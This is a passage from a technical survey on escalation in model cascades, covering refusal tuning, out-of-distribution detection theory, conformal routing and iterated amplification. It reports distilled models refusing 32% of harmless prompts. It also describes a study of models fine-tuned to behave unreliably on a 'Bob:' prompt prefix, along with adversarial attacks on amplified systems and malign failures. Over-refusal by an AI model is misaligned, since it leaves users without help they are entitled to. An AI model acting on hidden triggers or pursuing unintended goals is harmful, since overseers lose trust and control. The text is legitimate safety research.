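Distillation can also teach a model to abstain when the training data include unanswerable questions. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) trained students on SQuAD 2.0, which mixes questions that a given passage answers with questions that it doesn't. The students' rates of correct abstention were 71.6% and 73.0% for two model families, higher than their strong teacher's. But a model can tell whether a passage contains the answer by reading it, whereas a cheap model usually has to recognise that its own memory lacks the answer.

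### The default answer comes from the unfamiliar training examples

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account of why refusal tuning works. Katie Kang also led the 2023 work on networks that drift towards a constant guess. The 2024 paper finds a similar drift in fine-tuned language models, but towards a different output.

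When a model fine-tunes on a question it has the background to answer, it can learn to produce the right answer. On a question about something it never learned in pretraining, it has little to build on. It can still lower its loss by learning which kinds of answer go with such questions. The best it can do without using the question is a blind guess:

$$q^* = \underset{q}{\arg\min} \sum_{j \in U} \mathcal{L}(q, t_j)$$

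Here $q$ is a single distribution over answers that the model gives to every question, $U$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and $t_j$ is the target answer or reward for example $j$. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model falls back on $q$ whenever a later question is unfamiliar. Unlike the constant in the 2023 work, which reflected all the training labels, $q$ reflects only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, which a developer can change.

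They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and TriviaQA's short open-ended ones. They scored how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was by drawing 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. For MMLU, they scored a question as more unfamiliar the less probability the model gave to the right option. They then changed only the targets of the unfamiliar examples.

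Two models received supervised fine-tuning on different MMLU training sets. In the first set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

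An experiment on TriviaQA compared three sets of training targets. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. When the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned to questions at random, the model declined at about the same rate whether the question was familiar or not. The number of refusals in training therefore matters much less than which questions they are paired with.

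In the reinforcement learning experiments, the model could answer or abstain. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3. A random guess among four options scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average, which is better than −3, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. In the other version, abstaining scored 0, and the model increasingly abstained.

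A reward model scores answers to provide feedback for reinforcement learning. It learned to score unfamiliar answers as correct when all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct, and as wrong when they were all wrong.

Kang and colleagues used the last result to make models write more accurate biographies and plot summaries. They trained one reward model on answers sampled from Llama 2 7B itself, whose answers on subjects it didn't know were mostly wrong, so that unfamiliar claims came with low rewards. They trained a second on answers from GPT-3.5, which knows things Llama doesn't. That one vastly overestimated the quality of answers on unfamiliar subjects. The share of true facts in the resulting texts was:

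| | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards learned from GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards learned from Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an obscure title, the supervised model made up a small yellow dog and its owner, while the model trained with the cautious rewards gave one vague sentence about puppets.

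These results suggest a risk in distilling a language model on a stronger model's answers. The teacher answers many questions that the student can't, so the student trains on unfamiliar examples with confident targets and may learn to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer. That would fit the 8.15% refusal rate above, though the study that found it didn't test this explanation.

### Making "escalate" the default

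In a cascade, the same method would train the model to output a signal to escalate instead of "I don't know." *Purging the Gray Zone* describes methods that add a dedicated rejection token to a model's vocabulary and move probability onto it when the model is unsure. Such a token could trigger the stronger model. A developer would run the student on the transfer set, then use the teacher's answer as the training target where the student can learn it and the rejection token where it can't.

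Reinforcement learning could reward the cheap model for the result of the whole cascade. Suppose a right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and escalating subtracts $c$. The policy with the highest expected reward is then the optimal rule derived earlier, which escalates when the stronger model's chance of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than $c$. If the stronger model gets 60% of the unfamiliar training questions right and $c$ is 0.05, escalating earns 0.55 on average. A blind guess earns 0.25 with four options and almost nothing on an open question, so the cheap model learns to escalate by default. If the stronger model gets only 27% right, escalating earns 0.22, so the default on four-option questions is to guess.

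It is uncertain how far such a default would hold. Kang and colleagues deliberately drew their test questions from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions, to separate unknown subjects from unknown formats. They expect nonsensical output when the format is unknown. So the fallback works for new subjects in a known kind of quiz, but they didn't test it on new kinds of task. Their unfamiliarity scores measure how badly the pretrained model does, so a question that is merely difficult also counts as unfamiliar.

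R-Tuning's transfer to other domains is the most direct evidence that such training can work. DiSRouter, the system described earlier that trains each model to decline questions, also reportedly worked on three datasets outside its training. However, P(IK), after training on trivia, ranked arithmetic questions well but did poorly on story completion. None of these tests involved training a cheap model to escalate by default and then sending its queries from an unseen domain to a stronger model. All of them also used public question sets, which may have appeared in some form in the models' pretraining data.

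### The price of caution

Needless caution does less harm in a cascade than in a chatbot that works alone. A chatbot that declines a question it could have answered leaves the user without an answer. A cascade passes the question on, so the user still gets an answer, usually a better one, but it takes longer and costs more.

Training a cheap model to be more cautious can add a lot to the cascade's cost. In the earlier example of 100,000 queries, 1% of them unfamiliar, the cheap model escalated 5% of familiar queries and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and the cascade cost 153,500 units. If cautious training raises those rates to 15% and 90%, the cascade escalates 15,750 queries and costs 257,500 units. That includes 500 more unfamiliar queries than before, at an added cost of 208 units each, or about 21 calls to the stronger model. Even if the stronger model answers all 500 correctly, the training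 pays off only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than 208 units, leaving aside any errors it corrects on familiar queries.

An operator can limit unnecessary escalation by keeping the model's caution adjustable. Outlier exposure, an extra class, Gatekeeper and the probability of a rejection token all provide a score with an adjustable threshold, whereas a model that only writes "I don't know" does not. But a threshold only helps if the model is cautious about the right inputs. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, the distilled models that declined 8.15% of questions about recent events also refused 32% of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.52% for the ordinary instruction-tuned models. Lowering a threshold to stop the refusals of harmless prompts would remove more of the refusals about recent events.

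## What can be guaranteed about escalation on unfamiliar inputs?

Familiar data alone can't guarantee that a cheap model will escalate the right unfamiliar inputs. Every known guarantee also requires either an assumption about how new inputs relate to old ones or extra information, such as a batch of the new inputs or answers from a mentor. Small neural networks rarely meet these conditions. Conformal methods work with any model, but their guarantees no longer hold when the inputs change.

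### One training set, two possible worlds

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and then finds a vase in the way. Its training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

Training data alone can't guarantee that a cheap model will make the right decision about whether to escalate an unfamiliar input. Two possible worlds can agree on every training input but differ on one new input, so that the cheap model's answer is right in one world, while in the other it is wrong and the stronger model would have corrected it. Training goes identically in both worlds, so the cheap model makes the same decision in both, and that decision is a mistake in one of them. More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two worlds would agree on that data too.

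A cheap model can avoid missed escalations by escalating whenever it can't rule out an error, but it may then escalate almost everything. A useful guarantee has to limit both missed escalations and calls to the stronger model.

### When a model can learn to spot novelty

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied learners that train only on familiar data and must both classify familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar ones. Given a collection of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, they call the task learnable if, for every pair, the learner's error approaches the lowest its class of rules allows as the training set grows.

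If the collection contains every possible pair, the task is not learnable for any class of rules that has any ability to tell familiar from unfamiliar. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. Suppose 20% of a soup classifier's familiar inputs show soup that looks like brown liquid in a cup, and 60% of its unfamiliar inputs show coffee that looks the same. If a tenth of all queries are unfamiliar, 18% of queries are these soup photos and 6% are these coffee photos, so keeping the lookalikes is better than escalating them. If half are unfamiliar, 10% are soup and 30% are coffee, so escalating is better. The training photos are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine which choice is better.

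Fang and colleagues prove that learning still fails even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, if the rules have finite VC dimension (a measure of how many ways they can divide up a set of inputs) and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. Networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar impossibility when they replaced the error rate with AUROC for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

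Detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable with a fully connected network of some size if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. But in the simplest case, with one familiar class, the network must be able to represent nearly every way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar. That would take about one bit of parameters per possible image, far more than any model has.

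The positive results assume limits on which unfamiliar distributions can occur. With finitely many familiar distributions and a bounded input space, the task is learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single rule does nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution assumed possible. An operator can't check this condition without a list of those unfamiliar distributions.

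Fang and colleagues also show that nearest-neighbour detection works, given enough data and suitable conditions, when a minimum distance $\tau$ separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones. They use this separation as a model of far OOD. In near OOD, familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, in which case detection may not be learnable, and they leave a theory of near OOD as an open question.

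Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe a cautious rule that shows what the minimum distance guarantees. The rule considers every situation that could have produced the training data, and accepts an input only if it would be unfamiliar in none of them. With a minimum distance $\tau$ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the rule accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. No unfamiliar input can lie that close, so the rule never accepts one, even with very few examples. More data only reduces the number of familiar inputs it flags by mistake.

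Covering the familiar region can take many examples, though. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is 0.1, and distance is the largest difference in any one feature. Five examples can cover the range of one feature, but covering 20 features takes $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion.

Garov and Chaudhuri count a task as learnable even if the amount of data needed depends on the distributions. Their results are:

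| Assumption about the inputs | Can a learner detect unfamiliar ones? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide | Not in general |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They never coincide, and one of the two distributions has a smoothly varying density | Yes |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex | Not with two or more features |
| As in the row above, and the familiar data have a density | Yes |

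The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. For the second and third rows, a fixed number of examples is enough if the size of the familiar region has a known limit. For the last row, no fixed number is enough even with that limit.

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Photographs don't form a convex region, since the average of two truck photos is a blur. The minimum distance may hold between raw pixels, but the number of examples needed there is impractically large. It may fail between a cheap network's features, as it did in the earlier experiment with dogs and cats. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, but an operator can't verify those properties for future inputs.

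### Answer correctly or say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed KWIK, a framework for learners that must recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For classification, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) defines the requirement as no wrong answers at all, so the learner must answer "I don't know" whenever it might be wrong. It then receives the right answer, as a cheap model can after escalating. A class of functions is KWIK-learnable if a learner can meet this requirement while saying "I don't know" no more than a fixed number of times. The learner must assume that the true function belongs to the class.

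In the truck-and-cat example, suppose the learner is given the exact form of the truck logit minus the cat logit, $a \cdot \text{wheels} + b \cdot \text{fur} + c \cdot \text{handlebars}$, but not the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. The stronger model's weights are 4, −4 and −4.

1. A truck arrives, with wheels only. The learner doesn't know $a$, so it escalates. The stronger model returns a lead of 4, which gives $a = 4$.
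2. A cat arrives, with fur only. The learner escalates again and gets $b = -4$.
3. A truck with a cat on its bonnet arrives. Every remaining choice of weights gives a lead of $4 - 4 = 0$, so the learner answers correctly although it has never seen such a picture.
4. A motorcycle arrives, with wheels and handlebars. The lead is $4 + c$, and $c$ could be anything, so the learner escalates. It gets a lead of 0 and works out that $c = -4$.

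After three escalations, the KWIK learner can answer every input. With $d$ features it never needs more than $d$ escalations, so 2,048 would be enough for the last layer of a ResNet-50 if the stronger model's logits were an exact weighted sum of those features. The distilled student described earlier got the motorcycle wrong because it used a single value of $c$, zero, whereas the KWIK learner considers every value that fits the data. Training several networks and escalating when they disagree approximates this with a handful of candidates, but the networks may all agree on a wrong answer.

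The method breaks down for very simple classifiers if the learner receives only labels. Suppose the right answer is "yes" above some unknown cutoff on a number line. If the learner knows that 0.3 is a "no" and 0.7 is a "yes", it can't answer for 0.5. However many labels it receives, some gap remains between the known "no"s and the known "yes"es. An adversary can always choose another input inside that gap, so the number of "I don't know"s has no limit. Neural networks can represent such a cutoff, so the same failure applies to them. The gap matters little when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, because after 1,000 inputs only about 0.2% of new ones fall inside it. If the distribution shifts, many more inputs can fall inside the gap.

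Some finite problems are nearly as bad. If exactly one of a million inputs is dangerous, and the learner keeps receiving new safe ones, it has to answer "I don't know" 999,999 times before it can be sure which one is dangerous. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a relaxed version of KWIK that allows a fixed number of mistakes. With one mistake allowed, the learner can answer "safe" every time, but its mistake will then be on the dangerous input.

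The assumption that the true function lies in the learner's class is the hardest to satisfy. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call it a major limitation. A learner that considered only wheels and fur would compute a lead of 4 for the motorcycle and answer "truck" without escalating. A cheap model is in much the same position, because it usually can't represent everything the stronger model computes. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021), Szita and Szepesvári's extension lets the truth lie outside the class, but the learner must know how far outside. For a cascade, that distance would have to cover unfamiliar inputs, where nobody has measured it.

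### Using the new inputs before answering them

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) instead gave the learner a batch of the unlabelled inputs it will be tested on. The batch may come from any distribution, or an adversary may choose it. The learner can abstain on any input. If the true rule belongs to a class with finite VC dimension and the learner has enough data, it gives few wrong answers on the batch and rarely abstains on familiar inputs. The framework is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q.

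Their algorithm searches for a rule that agrees with the learner's current rule on the training data but disagrees with it on as much of the batch as possible. The learner abstains where the two disagree, and the search repeats until no such rule disagrees on more than a small share of the batch. Suppose a batch of 1,000 pictures contains 100 motorcycles. A rule with a "handlebars" weight of 0 calls them trucks and one with a weight of −8 calls them cats, but both classify every training image correctly, so the learner abstains on the motorcycles. A single motorcycle in a batch of 10,000 may cause too little disagreement for the search to act on, so the guarantee is weakest for rare kinds of unfamiliar input.

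The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of abstentions in the batch. If every query is unfamiliar, the learner may escalate them all, which is arguably what a cascade should do.

An operator could collect such a batch from the cascade's own traffic, if users can wait for their answers. The other conditions are harder for a neural network to meet. The amount of labelled data required grows with the VC dimension, which for a network grows with the number of weights, so the guarantee is practically meaningless for a model with billions of weights. Finding the most disagreeing rule is also a hard optimisation problem, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to solve it. Kalai and Kanade (2021) reduced the computational requirement to a learner that can handle errors in one direction only, and showed that PQ learning can't require less, but ordinary network training isn't guaranteed to meet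 that requirement either.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) proposed accepting or rejecting the batch as a whole, in a framework called testable learning with distribution shift. If the unlabelled batch passes the algorithm's test, the learner's classifier is guaranteed to have low error on it. A batch from the training distribution must pass with high probability. They proved results for simple classes of rules, such as a single flat boundary, with training inputs from well-behaved distributions, such as a bell curve, but photographs and text satisfy neither condition.

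Rejecting a whole batch is also expensive, because every query in it then goes to the stronger model.

### Asking a mentor

Trial and error gives no protection against mistakes that can't be undone. Plaut illustrates this with a learner that must choose between two actions. One leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the learner can't find out which is which without trying one.

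In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner ask a mentor instead. In a sequel, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to environments where actions can have irreversible effects. The learner mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but when its situation is too different from those it has met, it asks the mentor, who demonstrates what to do.

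The proof assumes local generalization, meaning that what the learner learns about one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. Under this assumption and standard conditions on learnability, the total shortfall from the mentor's reward and the number of queries to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if queries grew with the square root of the number of steps, the learner would make 100 queries in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so its query rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

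A simplified rule shows why questions become rarer. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner asks about an input only if it has not already asked about one within 0.1 of it. It can then ask at most ten times, however many inputs arrive. If each input instead has 20 such numbers, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one of them, the limit is $10^{20}$, so the learner could keep asking about nearly every input for as long as anyone used it.

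The mentor comparison suits a cascade, with the stronger model as the mentor. But the algorithm needs perfect distances between situations, a requirement Plaut calls unrealistic. If a cheap network measures distance by its own features, and those features are identical for a motorcycle and a truck, it computes a distance of zero and never escalates the motorcycle. Local generalization can also fail when two nearly identical inputs need different answers.

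An experiment that Plaut describes shows how hard it can be to recognise when to ask. An agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared rules for when to do so. Two sophisticated detectors, an ensemble of networks and a method called SVDD that learns a boundary around the training data, did no better than asking at random. The two best rules had only moderate success. One asked when the agent's highest action probability fell below a threshold. The other had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so in effect it asked more often on levels that took longer. Plaut suspects that moving one small object is a subtler change than those that out-of-distribution detectors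 usually face.

Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner without the mentor. It either acts or takes a safe option worth zero, and it learns how good its actions are by trying them, first close to familiar situations and then gradually further away. They assume that rewards change gradually with distance and that situations arrive independently from one distribution. A cascade, by contrast, usually gets feedback only when it escalates and receives the stronger model's answer. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* studies this situation, in which abstaining both prevents mistakes and provides feedback.

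### Conformal escalation

Conformal prediction makes no assumptions about the model, so it applies to any cheap model. It requires a calibration set of labelled examples that the model didn't train on.

1. For each example, compute a score that is high when the right label looks implausible to the model, such as one minus the probability of that label.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
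3. For a new input, list every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

If the new input is exchangeable with the 99 examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. (With tied scores, the chance of a low rank can only go up.) So the right label is on the list with a probability of at least 90%. In general,

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

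where $C(X)$ is the list and $\alpha$ the permitted share of misses. A poor model gets the same promise with longer lists, and Huang notes that small models tend to produce lists too long to be informative.

Suppose a cascade keeps an input with the cheap model only when that model's list of possible labels has a single entry. The guarantee on how often lists miss the correct label applies to all inputs together, not separately to those the cheap model keeps. If it allows an average of 10 misses per 100 inputs, and 50 of those inputs have single-label lists, all 10 misses could fall among those 50, an error rate of 20%. Huang's thesis develops a cascade that aims to preserve the larger model's reliability by having the small model answer only when its decision aligns with the larger model's.

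Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, set a limit on the kept inputs directly. Their router, like Nguyen's trained classifier, is a logistic regression on the question's embedding. It counts a question as unsafe to keep if keeping it would be a missed escalation. The promise is

$$\Pr\big(\Pr(\text{missed escalation} \mid \text{kept}) > \alpha\big) \le \delta$$

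where $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad threshold. To choose the threshold, they count missed escalations among the calibration questions it would keep and compute an upper confidence limit on the true rate. With $\delta = 0.1$, 22 kept questions without a miss are enough to certify a rate of at most 10%, and certifying 1% takes 230.

The method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU. The cheap model was Mixtral-8x7B and the stronger one was GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per question.

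| | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on missed escalations among kept questions | 30% | 20% |
| Share of questions kept | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Missed escalations among them | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Missed escalations if the cheap model kept everything | 35.4% | 21.6% |
| Saving compared with GPT-4 alone | 35% | 87% |

The limits held, but they are loose. On GSM8K, more than a quarter of the answers Mixtral kept were wrong when GPT-4 would have been right. By Uddin and Bauer's formula, a router must keep safe questions at 1.28 times the rate of unsafe ones to meet a 30% limit on GSM8K. A 5% limit would require 10.4 times by the same formula, far beyond a router whose AUROC for separating safe from unsafe questions was 0.578. When no threshold passes, the method escalates every question.

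An ordinary threshold, tuned on separate data without a confidence limit, had a rate of 31.7% on GSM8K, which Uddin and Bauer present as a violation of the 30% target. It kept only about 670 test questions, so the excess is within sampling error. They also test many thresholds and pick the lowest that passes, but the confidence limit strictly covers only one threshold chosen in advance. They cite a stricter search that starts from the highest threshold.

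The larger problem for unfamiliar inputs is that the guarantee depends on exchangeability. In the earlier example, the cheap model kept 95% of familiar queries and 60% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 5% of the familiar answers it keeps and all of the unfamiliar ones are missed escalations. If 1% of queries are unfamiliar, both during calibration and in use, 5.6% of all the answers it keeps are missed escalations, and an operator with enough calibration data could certify a limit of 6%. If unfamiliar queries then rise to 10% of the total, the rate rises to 11.2%, although the threshold and the certificate have not changed. Even before the rise, the certificate is valid although every unfamiliar answer the cheap model keeps is wrong. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that shifts can break exchangeability and that some groups of queries may exceed the overall limit.

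Several methods relax the assumption. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues showed that conformal prediction still works under covariate shift if the calibration examples are weighted by how much more common such inputs have become. The operator must know or estimate those weights, and no weight helps if the calibration set contains nothing like the new inputs. Uddin and Bauer point to adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. It makes the lists longer after each miss and shorter after each success, so the long-run share of misses approaches the target even when the inputs change. This requires feedback after every prediction on whether the list contained the right label, and a cascade doesn't get that feedback for inputs it doesn't escalate.

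An operator could get some of that feedback by also sending a random sample of kept queries to the stronger model. In the example with 1% unfamiliar queries, the cheap model keeps 94,650 of 100,000. Checking 1% of those takes about 950 extra calls and adds roughly 6% to the cascade's cost. Because this is a random sample of the queries that actually arrived, a confidence limit computed from it holds for that period whatever the mix of inputs, provided the stronger model's answers are a good enough standard. But the limit covers only answers that users have already received, and the sample would include only about six of the 600 unfamiliar queries that the cheap model kept.

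## What would missed escalations do to a scheme that distils models repeatedly?

In an ordinary cascade, a missed escalation produces one wrong answer. In a scheme that distils models repeatedly, that answer can also enter the next model's training data, where it looks like any other answer. Researchers have debated how much harm this would do more than they have tested it. They disagree about whether later steps could undo the errors and whether the scheme needs its models to recognise unfamiliar questions at all.

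### The 2018 objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed iterated amplification as a way to build capable AI systems that stay under human control. It repeats two steps.

1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, $A_i$, splitting each question into parts and giving the parts to the copies. This slow combination is the amplified system, $B_i$.
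2. Distillation trains a fast model, $A_{i+1}$, to give the amplified system's answers directly. The new model replaces the old copies.

$$B_i = \text{Amplify}(A_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = \text{Distill}(B_i)$$

In his 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Three other criticisms won the money, but one commenter's objection was about escalation. As the commenter understood the scheme, a model that lacks confidence in its answer passes the question to the model from the previous round, and so on down to the human at level 0. Each level must recognise which questions lie outside its training. If a model is underconfident, the people at the bottom get too much work. If it is overconfident during training, the next model learns the wrong thing, and if it is overconfident in use, it acts badly with little supervision.

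The range of questions also widens with every round. The commenter imagined an AI that begins with simple optimisation problems in its supply chain and ends up weighing plans for world domination. Nobody can train the detector at level 3 on the questions that level 8 will face, because those questions don't exist yet. The detector would work only if the range widened slowly enough to keep new questions within its reliable region, which the commenter considered a dangerous assumption. Outlier exposure has the same difficulty, but here the scheme itself generates the unfamiliar inputs.

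The commenter considered training a single model on its own output, but the model could drift, and the drift might look stable until the model became more capable. The commenter was more hopeful about a separate, reliable detector. Building one might be as hard as building general AI, but it might also be easier than alignment, and the work could help safety more than capabilities. The problem mostly disappears where answers are easy to check, as with mathematical proofs.

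### Ten chances to miss

Suppose a question should travel through ten levels to reach the human, and level $i$ wrongly keeps it with probability $p_i$. If the misses are independent, the chance that some level keeps it is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i)$$

| Miss rate at each level | Chance of at least one miss in ten levels |
|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 9.6% |
| 5% throughout | 40.1% |
| 5% at first, halving at each level | 9.7% |
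| 1% at first, rising by half at each level | 72.8% |

The chance of no mistake shrinks exponentially with depth, while the chance of a mistake rises almost in proportion to depth at first and then levels off towards certainty. The commenter was therefore slightly off in writing that the chance of a mistake grows exponentially. The commenter is right that, for a chain of unlimited length, the sum of $\log(1-p_i)$ must converge, so the miss rate has to fall fast enough from level to level. Halving it at each level is fast enough, and the total chance of a mistake then stays near 9.7% however many levels follow.

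Assuming that the misses are independent probably overstates the risk, because each model learns from the one before and all ten may miss the same questions. With a 1% miss rate at every level, the chance that at least one model misses a given question is 1% if the misses overlap completely, 9.6% if they are independent, and 10% if they never overlap. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for that rate.

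A constant miss rate is probably an optimistic assumption, because questions get stranger as the scheme proceeds and a student that trains on a wrong answer may later give it with full confidence. The starting rates may also be too low. At a miss rate of 60%, slightly below what Li and colleagues measured on images, only 40% of unfamiliar questions would be escalated past the first level, 16% past the second and about one in 10,000 past all ten. But an operator could set a stricter threshold and pay for more escalation, and some of the questions that weren't escalated would still get correct answers.

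### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that what the commenter described does happen in amplification, but that the main mechanism is splitting a question into simpler pieces. An earlier model generally costs about as much to run as a later one, so handing it the question gains little. After enough splitting, an unfamiliar question should become a set of familiar ones, so no weaker but more robust model has to handle it whole.

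He agreed with the commenter that the range of questions shifts and that the scheme needs a guarantee on a distribution nobody can sample from. He called this "clearly pretty hard" but significantly easier than the whole alignment problem.

He also accepted that a model may guess wrongly about what people want, as long as it keeps treating the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversibly bad because of it. He was optimistic that a smarter agent could recognise the really bad failures, that a model that never makes them is easy enough to learn, and that some combination of techniques would find such a model, but he added that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

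Finally, he argued that "anomaly detection" is the wrong frame because it implies that the process generating the data has changed, and a catastrophe can happen without such a change. Suppose a model fails disastrously on one in ten million ordinary messages. A training set of a million messages would probably contain no such case, but a billion messages from the same source would contain about a hundred, and a perfect novelty detector would flag none of them because the source hasn't changed.

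Christiano later posed a problem with a similar name, mechanistic anomaly detection, which is the problem of telling whether a model produced an answer by its usual internal process. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied an instance of it in 2023. It fine-tuned language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:", then looked for ways to tell the two behaviours apart without labelled examples. The question can be familiar in both cases, which fits Christiano's complaint about the older frame. However, this approach can still miss inputs that should have been escalated. If a network's features are the same for a motorcycle and a truck, it reaches "truck" by its usual process both times, and there may be nothing abnormal inside it to find.

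### Splitting a question nobody noticed was strange

If the person and the copies routinely split every question, they have less need to notice when one is odd. The pieces also stay small. A participant in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems* gave a reason to limit what each copy sees, which is that its inputs in use then resemble its training inputs more closely than a large mass of unusual data would.

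A system that splits a request into familiar questions still has to choose the right ones. Suppose a warehouse system receives a request to store a new cleaning product next to the bleach. It checks whether there is room, whether the shelf will bear the weight and when the lorry arrives. These are familiar questions and it answers them correctly, but it never checks whether the two products react with each other. A model that had recognised the product as new might have checked that too.

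Two critics in the thread also raised the risk of deliberate attacks. Eric Langlois, whose comment won $3,000, argued that even if no single copy sees enough to be corrupted, the system as a whole may be able to carry out arbitrary computation, so an attacker could find inputs that make it produce almost anything. He credited William Saunders with the further argument that limiting what each copy sees, which keeps each piece familiar, may make malicious inputs harder for the system to detect.

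Christiano's scheme also relies on voting among copies to remove errors, which he calls reliability amplification. If three copies each miss an unfamiliar question 5% of the time, independently, a majority misses it only 0.7% of the time, and the chance of a miss over ten levels falls from 40.1% to 7.0%. But three copies of one network are hardly independent. If they all have the same blind spot, they vote unanimously for the wrong answer and the chance stays at 40.1%. In what another entrant for the prize called hidden error amplification, voting removes an error that a well-behaved copy could identify, while a small error that no copy can detect spreads through thousands of copies in the next round.

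The amount of computation is a further difficulty. If every question splits into three parts, and this happens ten times over, the system has to answer 59,049 of the smallest questions. Distillation is meant to avoid this, since the distilled model answers in one go. But someone or something must then decide which questions the distilled model may answer directly and which still need splitting, and that is the escalation decision again. A separate checker could make it, but the checker would also have to recognise which questions need splitting.

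### Which failures have to be avoided

In a February 2018 post, Christiano had already divided failures into two kinds. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a novel situation. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it, but it doesn't systematically work against human values. In a malign failure, the system stays competent and applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended. He thought that eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible.

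An ordinary missed escalation is a benign failure in this sense, so the figures in the table overstate the danger if Christiano is right about which errors count. Suppose one miss in a thousand has irreversible consequences. With a 1% miss rate at each of ten levels, about one in 10,000 of the questions that ought to reach the human would have such consequences, compared with the 9.6% that would be missed. In a system that handled a million of these questions, that would still be about a hundred cases. Christiano also says that benign failures in high-stakes situations may pose an existential risk, much as human incompetence may.

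The distinction has a practical advantage for Christiano. A novel input may require an ability the model lacks, and the training data would not reveal that. Malign behaviour, he argued, needs abilities that training built, so it must use parts of the model that were active on familiar data. Researchers could look for it there without the unfamiliar inputs. He hoped to combine such inspection with a search for inputs that trigger disasters and with mathematical proofs that none exist. One reader objected that a search has to find every way of failing, because missing one could allow a disaster. Christiano wrote that failures testers cannot find will occur naturally, and that worst-case performance is one of the most likely reasons his approach might prove impossible.

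He had once listed a fourth technique, implicit ensembles, which resembles escalating whenever several networks disagree. He gave up on it partly because he came to think that even a good KWIK bound, which limits how often a learner must answer "I don't know", would be mediocre.

Christiano acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of failure can also blur. If a system predicts what people want and then searches all possible plans for the one that best fits the prediction, a small mistake in the prediction leads to a plan that competently pursues the wrong thing. The mistake is benign, but its result is hard to tell from a malign failure. He proposed training for corrigibility, meaning roughly that the system keeps trying to help its operators and lets them correct it. He hoped this would sharpen the distinction but called the hope highly speculative.

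### Treating a guess as provisional

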